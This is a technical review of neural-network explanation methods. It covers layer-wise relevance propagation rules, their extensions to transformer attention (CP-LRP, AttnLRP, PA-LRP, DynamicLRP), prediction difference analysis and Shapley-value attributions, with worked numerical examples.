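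Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that this practice had spread because the heatmaps looked better to people. They tested it by measuring the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. Their main score divides this share by the fraction of the image the box covers, so a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1 and small objects count for more.

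They used two networks. One was CaffeNet with about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where one picture often contains several kinds of object. The other was VGG-16 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each. The average scores were:

| Set-up | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
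| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α = 1 everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Even spread | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The composites beat both uniform rules on both datasets, but which uniform rule does better depends on the dataset. LRP-0 does badly on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to that network's greater depth and the resulting noise. The α = 1 rule does badly on Pascal VOC because it tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class it is explaining.

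The advantage on ImageNet is smaller than it appears in the table. Without the correction for box size, the α = 1 composite put 69.0% of its positive relevance in the box, slightly less than the 69.9% for α = 1 everywhere. The best composite reached 71.4%. The ImageNet result for α = 2 everywhere is unclear because the published table has two rows with that label, at 1.80 and 1.70.

As with the pasted dog, the test is valid only if the networks relied on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by painting over either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. The class score consistently fell more when they covered the object. This supports using the test for averages over thousands of images, but the background may still have mattered in many of them.

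### When the heatmap ignores the class

The α = 1 rule tends to highlight every object, and its heatmaps can be nearly the same whichever class they explain. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used the rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for a single picture of a cat and a dog. The two heatmaps were almost identical. After both were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them was 0.000371.

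Sixt and colleagues also ran a randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. Since the last layer determines the predicted class, a heatmap that explains the prediction should change when that layer's weights are randomised. With α = 1 the map hardly changed, except that its sign sometimes flipped. On 200 ImageNet images, the maps stayed very similar even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

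The cause is mathematical. With α = 1, every neuron passes its relevance down in shares that are never negative, and repeated mixing in such shares evens out differences. Imagine layers of two neurons each, left and right. In every layer, the left neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the right neuron sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. Suppose "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left and "dog" with all of it on the right:

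- After one layer, the left neuron holds 70% for "cat" and 40% for "dog".
- After two layers, it holds 61% and 52%.
- After five layers, it holds about 57.2% and 57.0%.

The gap shrinks to 30% of its size in each layer, so the starting point soon stops mattering. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change the overall strength or sign of the heatmap but not its pattern.

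Negative shares can prevent this. If the left neuron sent 2 to the left and −1 to the right for each unit of relevance, and the right neuron did the reverse, the gap between left and right would triple in every layer. Signed shares therefore keep classes apart, but the same growth can amplify small differences into noise.

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and checking how closely they aligned in lower layers. With α = 1, the similarity exceeded 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and it came very close to 1 even in a network with six layers. The common setting of α = 2 also converged, despite its negative shares, but LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it converged too when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, which is good evidence for their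 explanation.

Gibaru and Nyiri have since confirmed this insensitivity on VGG-16. For each of 50 photographs, they ranked the pixels by the size of their scores, once for the network's top class and once for its second. The average correlation between the two rankings rounded to 1.00 for both α = 1 and α = 2, compared with 0.76 for LRP-0. Even 0.76 is quite high, perhaps because LRP-0 multiplies the gradients for both classes by the same pixel values.

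### How serious the problem is

One proposed remedy is to use composites. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat for which uniform rules give nearly the same VGG-16 heatmap for either class, while composites mark a different animal for each. Sixt and colleagues found this remedy only partly effective. On VGG-16, the LRP-0 part of the composite can affect which regions of the picture get more relevance. But convergence begins at the alpha-beta layers, so the class can't change which details stand out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, even the regions stayed much the same across classes.

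Another remedy is to subtract the heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one, but this can cancel out relevant features. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, cite work by Jung and colleagues in which this happened.

Defenders of LRP have also questioned whether the convergence matters in practice. In 2022, Arras and colleagues evaluated LRP on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of artificial scenes in which the right region is known. According to Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues, the evaluation did not confirm the earlier doubts about LRP and placed it among the best methods. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might matter only as the number of layers becomes very large, or that the apparent insensitivity might come from explanations that don't discriminate between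 classes.

Shared processing between classes can't fully explain why heatmaps look alike under α = 1. A classifier trained on pictures of single objects can share most of its processing between classes and separate them only near the end, and accurate heatmaps for two classes would then look alike. But the random starting vectors had nothing to do with classes and still converged under α = 1, while they didn't converge under LRP-0 in the same networks. The composite heatmaps of the dog and the cat also suggest that VGG-16 separates the two animals to some extent.

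A noisy heatmap passes the randomisation test easily, because almost any change to the network rearranges the noise. In Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments, LRP-0 was the most sensitive to the class, but it did worst when they blurred patches of the picture to test whether the highlighted ones mattered more to the prediction. On their scale, where higher is better and a random map scores about 0, LRP-0 scored 0.05 and α = 1 scored 0.43. Passing a randomisation test is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap is accurate, although failing one is still a reason to distrust the heatmap as an explanation for a particular class.

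The class hardly matters for some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the scan contains no competing object. The α = 1 rule is much riskier for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

### Tuning gamma

Increasing gamma moves the rule gradually from LRP-0 to α = 1, so an intermediate value could in principle offer a compromise between noise and insensitivity. Unlike ε, gamma has no units, so a given value has the same effect whether a layer's sums are large or small. The best value may still differ between networks.

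Binder and colleagues (2025) compared settings on three image networks, using a pixel-removal test like the earlier one for ε and averaging the results over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The heatmaps did worse when γ was too low or when β in the alpha-beta rule was too high. For SwinV2-Tiny, an image transformer, they present γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. They also show one heatmap from an automatically tuned variant.

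A high β can inflate the magnitude of relevance as it propagates down through the layers. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron can turn one unit of relevance into two positive units and one negative unit. The total is still one, but the absolute values now sum to three. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the absolute scores under this setting summed to a median of 21 times the output.

Binder and colleagues also studied averaging heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of a picture to reduce noise. They derived limits on how quickly the average converges. These limits depend on the size of the network's weights for LRP-ε and gradients, but not for the alpha-beta rule.

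A γ of 1,000 makes the rule almost the same as α = 1, so tuning γ with a pixel-removal test can move it towards values where the heatmaps no longer differ between classes. If a picture contains only one object, a heatmap that covers the object will do well on such a test, even if it would look the same for every class. Anyone who tunes γ this way should also compare the heatmaps for two classes on a picture that contains both.

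## Extending LRP to transformers

The propagation rules described so far divide relevance among inputs that a neuron multiplies by fixed weights and adds up. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also multiply activations by each other, so they need additional rules.

### What an attention layer computes

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In an attention layer, information moves between tokens. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of trained weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To work out how much token j takes from token i, it multiplies j's query by i's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a raw score. A softmax turns all of j's raw scores into attention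 weights that add up to 1, and the output for token j is the average of all the values, weighted by attention. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Suppose a token attends to two others, with raw scores of 2.2 and 1.1. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the two tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and 0, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

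Several steps here don't fit the rules for weighted sums:

- In the product 0.75 × 4, the 0.75 is not a trained weight. It depends on the input just as the 4 does. The same goes for queries and keys.
- The softmax couples its inputs, because raising one raw score lowers every other attention weight.
- Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which typically subtract the mean of a vector and divide by its standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), but so does (6, 2), because the divisor depends on the input.

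On a ReLU network, gradient times input gives the same relevance scores as LRP-0, so it is a natural first method to try on a transformer. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains why it fails there. In the example, the relevance scores add up to 4.65, but the output is 3. The extra 1.65 is twice the covariance between the raw scores and the values. Some covariance is likely in practice because both come from the same token vectors.

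Gradient times input loses relevance in a normalisation layer because doubling the input vector barely changes the output, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. The fraction of relevance that remains is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for transformers trained on film reviews and on handwritten digits. For the digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. Because a higher output tended to come with a lower sum, those scores can't sensibly be read as shares of the output.

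### Holding the attention weights fixed

The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. O = AV then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 applies:

R(Vᵢ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢ / Oⱼ) × R(Oⱼ)

In the example, the first token contributed all of the output, so it gets a relevance of 3 and the second token gets 0. The queries and keys get no relevance, and the total is correct.

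CP-LRP treats normalisation the same way. It holds the divisor fixed, which leaves only the subtraction of a mean, a weighted sum. A programmer marks the attention weights and divisors as constants, then runs gradient times input on the modified network, which takes no longer than on the original. In the comparison on film reviews and digits, the CP-LRP scores added up to nearly the right total, with small gaps that probably came from biases.

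*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had already fixed one factor in recurrent networks. When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all the relevance.

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP by replacing every word of a text with a blank placeholder, restoring the words from the highest score to the lowest, and recording the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, the average probability was 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the averages were 0.920 and 0.939.

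Most of this gain came from the normalisation rule, which on its own reached 0.907 on SST-2 and 0.935 on IMDB. The attention rule on its own reached 0.855 and 0.911, which is worse than using neither rule. Adding it to the normalisation rule helped on all nine datasets, but only by 0.001 to 0.015. This insertion test is therefore much better evidence for holding the divisor constant than for holding the attention weights constant.

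The attention rule is also open to the clear objection that it ignores how tokens influence the attention weights. Without the second token in the example, the first would have received all the attention, and the output would have been 4. The second token lowered the output by drawing attention away, but CP-LRP gives it a score of zero. CP-LRP also gives no credit to the query, which helped determine where the attention went.

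### Dividing relevance between weights and values

AttnLRP, the method that Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced, also sends relevance through the attention weights. Applying LRP-0 separately to both factors of AV would count everything twice, since the weights and the values would each get a relevance of 3 in the example. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half:

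R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) × R(Oⱼₚ)

Here p indexes the entries of a value vector. The rule for Vᵢₚ has the same terms but sums them over j. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The product would be zero if either factor were zero, so the two factors contribute equally.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, as in deep Taylor decomposition, but takes it at the actual raw scores instead of at a root point. For raw scores x and attention weights s, the rule is

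R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

For the example, the steps are:

- The output's relevance of 3 splits into 1.5 for the first token's value and 1.5 for its attention weight. The second token's value and weight get 0, because their product is 0.
- The first raw score gets 2.2 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.82. The second gets 1.1 × (0 − 0.25 × 1.5), or about −0.41.
- Each raw score is a query times a key, so its relevance splits in half again. The first key gets 0.41 and the second −0.21. The query collects the other two halves, which add up to 0.21.

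| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4.65 | −0.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.91 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP gives the second token a negative score, which matches its role as a distraction. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines whether such scores agree with leave-one-out, the change in output when a token is deleted.

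The total is only 1.91 because the softmax absorbed the remaining 1.09. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, because the attention weights are 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, even when all raw scores are zero. But the amount of lost relevance can be large. If both values in the example were 4, the output would be 4 however the attention was divided. The softmax rule would correctly assign no relevance to the raw scores, yet half of the output's relevance would still disappear.

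Earlier methods avoided this loss but gave worse results. Some spread the softmax's "bias" evenly over the raw scores, and others passed relevance through the softmax unchanged. Both can assign relevance to a raw score of zero, and the next step divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried the two approaches on a passage about Mount Everest, using the open language model LLaMA 2-7B, relevance scores reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵. CP-LRP and AttnLRP kept them between −4 and 4. AttnLRP highlighted the correct answer in the passage most strongly, while CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the marker that opens every text. This is one example from a paper promoting AttnLRP, but the extreme scores come from the division by zero, so they would occur elsewhere too.

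Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax layer alone. Its results therefore also depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to both raw scores in the example would leave the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance of the raw scores would change from 0.82 and −0.41 to about 4.6 and −4.2.

For normalisation, AttnLRP passes relevance through the division unchanged, which is nearly equivalent to holding the divisor fixed. Achtibat and colleagues derive this from a Taylor expansion around zero, so their main contribution here is to justify the rule CP-LRP already used.

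### Feed-forward blocks and gates

Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A basic feed-forward block computes weighted sums, applies an activation function to each, and computes weighted sums of the results. LRP-ε propagates relevance through the weighted sums. The activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

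As with tanh, this differs from gradient times input for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. If a neuron's sum is −1, gradient times input would reverse the sign of the relevance. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementations of LRP for transformers, including the one from 2022, didn't use an LRP rule for these activation functions. The early CP-LRP results therefore come from a network in which only some components had LRP rules.

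The feed-forward blocks of LLaMA 2 compute two sets of sums, apply an activation function to one set, and multiply the results, so that one factor acts as a gate for the other. AttnLRP again gives each factor half of the relevance. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP for their comparison by holding the gate fixed. They did the same for Mixtral 8x7B, in which a softmax also weights the outputs of several feed-forward blocks.

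### How much AttnLRP improves on CP-LRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with two tests. In the deletion test, they blanked out tokens or pixels from the highest score down, then from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A larger area is better. In the second test, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer in SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators have marked the answer.

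| Model and task | Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, photographs | Deletion | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Deletion | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Deletion | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Marked answer | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | Marked answer | 91% | 94% |

The first row uses the gamma rule for both methods. With LRP-ε, CP-LRP scored only 2.53 on ViT-B-16, an image transformer, so nearly all of the improvement there comes from gamma rather than from the new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues found that image transformers produce noisy heatmaps without gamma, while language models do not. They suggest this might be because text consists of discrete units. For image transformers, they recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters, which is how CP-LRP treats attention.

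AttnLRP's largest gain over CP-LRP is on Mixtral, but CP-LRP was not designed for that model's gates and routing. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither, the gain is three percentage points. Achtibat and colleagues also replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in one type of layer after another, and found improvements in every type. This suggests that much of the difference on Mixtral arises outside the attention layers.

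Other methods also did well on the marked answers. Attention rollout weighted by gradients, which traces attention weights through the layers and ignores the rest of the network, put its top score on the answer 91% of the time for Mixtral and 94% for Flan-T5-XL. AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time, matched the full extent of the answer better than AttnLRP on Mixtral, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72. The test assumes, like the one with the pasted dog, that the model relied on the marked part of the input. Achtibat and colleagues admit that this assumption is not entirely accurate. The subject–verb agreement test of Arras and colleagues is another comparison against known words.

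AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold as relevant. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one related to sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store. The two neurons clearly affect the output. But strongly amplifying a neuron might change the output even if its relevance had been low, so the experiment is weak evidence that AttnLRP ranked the neurons correctly.

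### Relevance for position

Attention alone takes no account of word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's vector at the input. Many newer language models, including the LLaMA and Qwen families, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave position no relevance of its own. In models that add position vectors at the input, this loses part of the total relevance.

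Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of a token and its position. If the network adds a position vector P to a token vector E, and an entry of the sum has relevance R(z), the position's part is

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) × R(z)

With E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 2, the token gets about 1.5 and the position about 0.5. For rotary encodings, the rotation multiplies the query or key, so in every layer PA-LRP follows AttnLRP and assigns half of the relevance of the rotated query and key to the position. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its vector and of its positions in all layers.

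Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on LLaMA 2-7B by restoring the words of IMDB reviews in order from highest score to lowest. The area under the squared error between the original output and the output for the incomplete text was 6.521, 14.5% lower than AttnLRP's 7.629. On LLaMA 3-8B, it was 7.7% lower than AttnLRP's for multiple-choice questions and about 3% lower for predicting the next word. For the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, they report a reduction of 51.41%, but this is for a variant that uses only the relevance of positions. The full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915.

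All of these gains were measured with insertion or deletion tests. For DeiT, a family of image transformers, Bakish and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with outlines that annotators drew around the objects. The overlap rose from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest of three models and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. In deletion tests on the same models, PA-LRP was better at identifying unimportant pixels, but in half of the comparisons it was worse at identifying the most important ones.

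It is also unclear how much of PA-LRP's improvement comes from position. The variant that uses only positional relevance did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign of how much earlier methods had missed. But with rotary encodings, positional relevance comes from queries and keys, which depend on the word as well as its position. The improvement may instead come from collecting relevance in every layer rather than only at the input.

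Their own ablation gives this some support. Without separate collection by layer, the average probability in the insertion test on LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. However, because the method collects only positive relevance, the final scores no longer show evidence against a prediction or add up to the output, even though the underlying rules conserve relevance.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

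LRP software usually attaches its rules to named layers, so each new architecture needs new code. The AttnLRP software, for example, uses a modified copy of every model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training neural networks already records every operation of a forward pass in a computation graph, which it uses to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP goes backwards through the same graph and applies each operation's rule.

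The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For a sum c = a + b, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP postpones the division using what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues down the graph until it reaches operations that did store their values, recalculates a and b from these, and then completes the postponed steps. Two branches can end up waiting for each other forever, for example where a transformer adds a block's output to its input. In that case, DynamicLRP searches ahead for the missing values before returning to the normal order.

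With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.92%. The models included language, image and audio transformers, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. This coverage makes the method convenient, but it doesn't show that the rules are good. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the rule for addition by dividing relevance according to the absolute size of each term, which has the drawback that Bach and colleagues found in ignoring signs.

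The evidence on accuracy is more modest. In a deletion test on ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. This tie is expected, because Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP for image transformers and had it skip the softmax. DynamicLRP produced 9.7 explanations per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but needed more memory. On VGG-16, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. The gain came from identifying unimportant pixels, but Zennit was slightly better at identifying the most important ones.

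Lee and Millan Arias also used the marked answers in SQuAD v2. The highest-scoring token was part of the answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. They ran no other explanation method on these two models, so the results don't show whether DynamicLRP finds the answer more often than other methods would.

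## How PDA makes a feature unknown and scores the change

PDA only runs the model forwards, so it needs no propagation rules. But making a feature unknown is difficult, because most models can't make a prediction unless every feature has a value.

In the 2008 paper, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko define the prediction difference for a feature Aᵢ as

f(x) − f(x without Aᵢ)

Here x is the input to explain and f(x) is the model's probability for a chosen class. One ordinary run of the model gives f(x). The other term is what the model would predict if Aᵢ were unknown, and they propose three ways to obtain it.

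### Three ways to make a feature unknown

The simplest way to make a feature unknown is to mark its value as missing, but Zintgraf and colleagues note that only a few classifiers allow this. A decision tree can do it by following every branch at a question about the missing feature, then averaging the results, weighted by how many training examples took each branch. Entering a zero marks the value as missing only if the model learned during training that zero means "missing". In the spam filter, a count of zero for "free" means that the email doesn't contain the word.

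Another way is to retrain the model without the feature. This requires the training data and a new model for every feature, and the new model may work differently from the one that needs explaining. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model used only one of them. If that one is removed, the retrained model can use the other and predict just as well. The removed feature then gets a score of 0, even though the original model relied on it.

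The third way keeps the original model. It runs the model once for each possible value of Aᵢ, with the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions.

### Which values to average over

The exact average weights each value by its probability given the other features:

f(x without Aᵢ) = Σₐ p(Aᵢ = a | the other features) × f(x with Aᵢ = a)

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But the weights are hard to estimate when there are many features, because hardly any training examples match x on every feature except Aᵢ. The 2008 method therefore uses marginal sampling, which replaces the weights with p(Aᵢ = a), the overall frequency of each value. Conditional sampling, which Zintgraf and colleagues later made practical for images, is meant to stay close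 to the exact weights.

The choice can change the score considerably. For example, the spam email contains "free" three times and "meeting" once, and we can assume that every email contains "free" either three times or not at all. The filter gives this email a 95% probability of being spam with "free" and about 0.1% without it.

- If 20% of all emails contain "free", the marginal average is about 19%, and "free" gets a score of 0.76.
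- If only 5% of the emails with one "meeting" contain "free", the exact average is about 5%, and the score is 0.90.

The two averages agree if Aᵢ is independent of the other features or if the model gives the same prediction for every value of Aᵢ.

The exact average isn't always more useful than marginal sampling. Suppose a model receives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but uses only the Celsius value. If that value is unknown, the Fahrenheit value still determines it, so the exact average equals the original prediction and Celsius gets a score of 0. Marginal sampling can give Celsius a large score, but it runs the model on inputs in which the two temperatures disagree. The exact score measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, while the marginal score is closer to measuring what the model uses.

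### The case of naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each feature by multiplication. In one version, the score for class y is

p(y) × p(y | a₁)/p(y) × p(y | a₂)/p(y) × …

For this version, the marginal approximation is exact. Averaging over the values of A₁ affects only the factor p(y | a₁)/p(y). The average of p(y | a₁), weighted by the frequency of each value, is p(y), so the factor becomes 1 and leaves the same classifier without A₁.

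This version treats the features as independent overall. The more common version assumes only that they are independent within each class, and it rescales the results so that the class probabilities add up to 1. The approximation is then no longer exact. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and each of two symptoms occurs in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with both symptoms has a 98.8% probability of being ill. If only the second symptom is known, the exact average gives the correct probability, 90%. The marginal average gives 74%, because it assigns the first symptom a probability of 50% when the second symptom makes it 82% likely. The prediction difference is therefore 0.24 instead of 0.09.

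### Three scores for the change

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offer three ways to express the change from p, the probability with the feature known, to q, the probability with it unknown.

- The difference of probabilities is p − q. It has no unit and lies between −1 and 1.
- The information difference is log₂ p − log₂ q, measured in bits.
- The weight of evidence is log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q)), also in bits. A score of 1 means that knowing the feature doubles the odds of the class.

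The three measures always have the same sign, but they can rank features differently. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% both give a probability difference of 0.10. The first rise scores higher on information difference (0.26 bits against 0.15), but the second scores much higher on weight of evidence (3.6 against 0.6).

The scores also differ in symmetry. With two classes, evidence for one should be equally strong evidence against the other. Unlike the information difference, the difference of probabilities and the weight of evidence have this property, because switching classes only reverses their sign.

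Logarithms cause trouble when a model is certain. A probability of 1 has infinite odds, and a probability of 0 has a logarithm of minus infinity. The remedy is the Laplace correction, which replaces every probability p with

(pN + 1) / (N + K)

where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. This moves the probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

### A worked example

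The 2008 paper illustrates the method with four features that are each 0 or 1. The class is 1 if A₁ = 1 and A₂ = A₃, and 0 otherwise, so A₄ is irrelevant. The training set has one row for each of the 16 combinations of values, and the model has learned the rule perfectly. The features are independent, so the exact and the marginal averages agree.

For x = (1, 0, 0, 1), the model gives class 1 a probability of 1. The score for A₁ takes four steps:

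1. With A₁ = 1 the probability is 1, and with A₁ = 0 it is 0. Both values are equally common, so the average is 0.5.
2. The Laplace correction turns the original 1 into (16 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 17/18. The average becomes (8 + 1)/18, which is still 0.5.
3. The odds are 17 with A₁ known and 1 with it unknown.
4. The weight of evidence is log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09.

Changing A₂ or A₃ alone also breaks the rule, so each gets 4.09 too. Changing A₄ makes no difference, so A₄ gets 0.

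The other two scores for A₁ use the same corrected probabilities, and calculating them for class 0 as well shows which ones are symmetric:

| Score for A₁ | For class 1 | For class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Information difference | 0.92 | −3.17 |
| Weight of evidence | 4.09 | −4.09 |

Without the correction, the first two scores for class 1 would be 0.5 and 1, and the weight of evidence would be infinite, so the correction determines how large it is. With 1,600 training rows instead of 16, the same rule and the same input would give A₁ a score of 10.64. Comparing weights of evidence between models trained on different amounts of data is therefore risky, at least when the models are very confident.

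### When no single change matters

Now take x = (0, 0, 1, 0). The model gives class 1 a probability of 0 because A₁ is 0 and also because A₂ differs from A₃. If we set A₁ to 1, the probability stays at 0 because A₂ and A₃ still differ. If we change A₂ or A₃ instead, it stays at 0 because A₁ is still 0. All three scores are therefore 0 for every feature.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko call this the main weakness of their method. The zeros are correct in that making any single feature unknown would not have changed the prediction. But they explain very little, because a model that ignored its input would get the same four zeros.

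*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of "1 OR 1". Either value alone is enough to make the result 1, so a method that hides one value at a time would assign no importance to either. In neural networks, this situation is called saturation.

The weakness comes from features that interact. Varying one feature at a time works well in an additive model, where each feature contributes separately to a sum. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the method gives scores of 1 and −1. Each score is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is the standard way to explain a linear model.

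### Varying sets of features together

The remedy is to make sets of features unknown as well as single features. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja proposed doing this for every possible set, retraining the classifier for each set. The 2010 version keeps the original model and averages over the unknown values instead.

Knowing the prediction for every set still leaves the problem of turning all those numbers into one score per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko do this by splitting the predictions into interactions. An interaction is the part of a set's effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. For x = (0, 0, 1, 0), the starting point is the average prediction with nothing known, which is 1/4 for class 1:

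- Knowing A₁ alone lowers the prediction to 0, an effect of −1/4.
- Knowing A₂ or A₃ alone has no effect, but knowing both lowers the prediction to 0. Their interaction is −1/4.
- Knowing all three also lowers the prediction only to 0, although the two effects above add up to −1/2. The three-way interaction is therefore +1/4.

This also explains the zeros. The 2008 method in effect gives each feature the full amount of every interaction it takes part in, so A₁ gets −1/4 + 1/4 = 0, and A₂ and A₃ also get 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead divide each interaction equally among its members, so A₁ gets −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6, and A₂ and A₃ each get −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls the 2008 kind of score a full individual effect and the divided kind a partial one.

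The table compares the two for both inputs, using differences of probabilities without the Laplace correction:

| Feature | (1, 0, 0, 1), one at a time | (1, 0, 0, 1), all sets | (0, 0, 1, 0), one at a time | (0, 0, 1, 0), all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| A₂ | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.04 |
| A₃ | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.04 |
| A₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

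The all-sets scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction of 0.25. They also distinguish A₁, which can rule out class 1 by itself, from A₂ and A₃, which can only do so together.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that these scores are Shapley values, the game-theory formula that the AttnLRP paper later cited for dividing relevance between two factors. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, features with identical effects get identical scores, a feature that never has an effect gets 0, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

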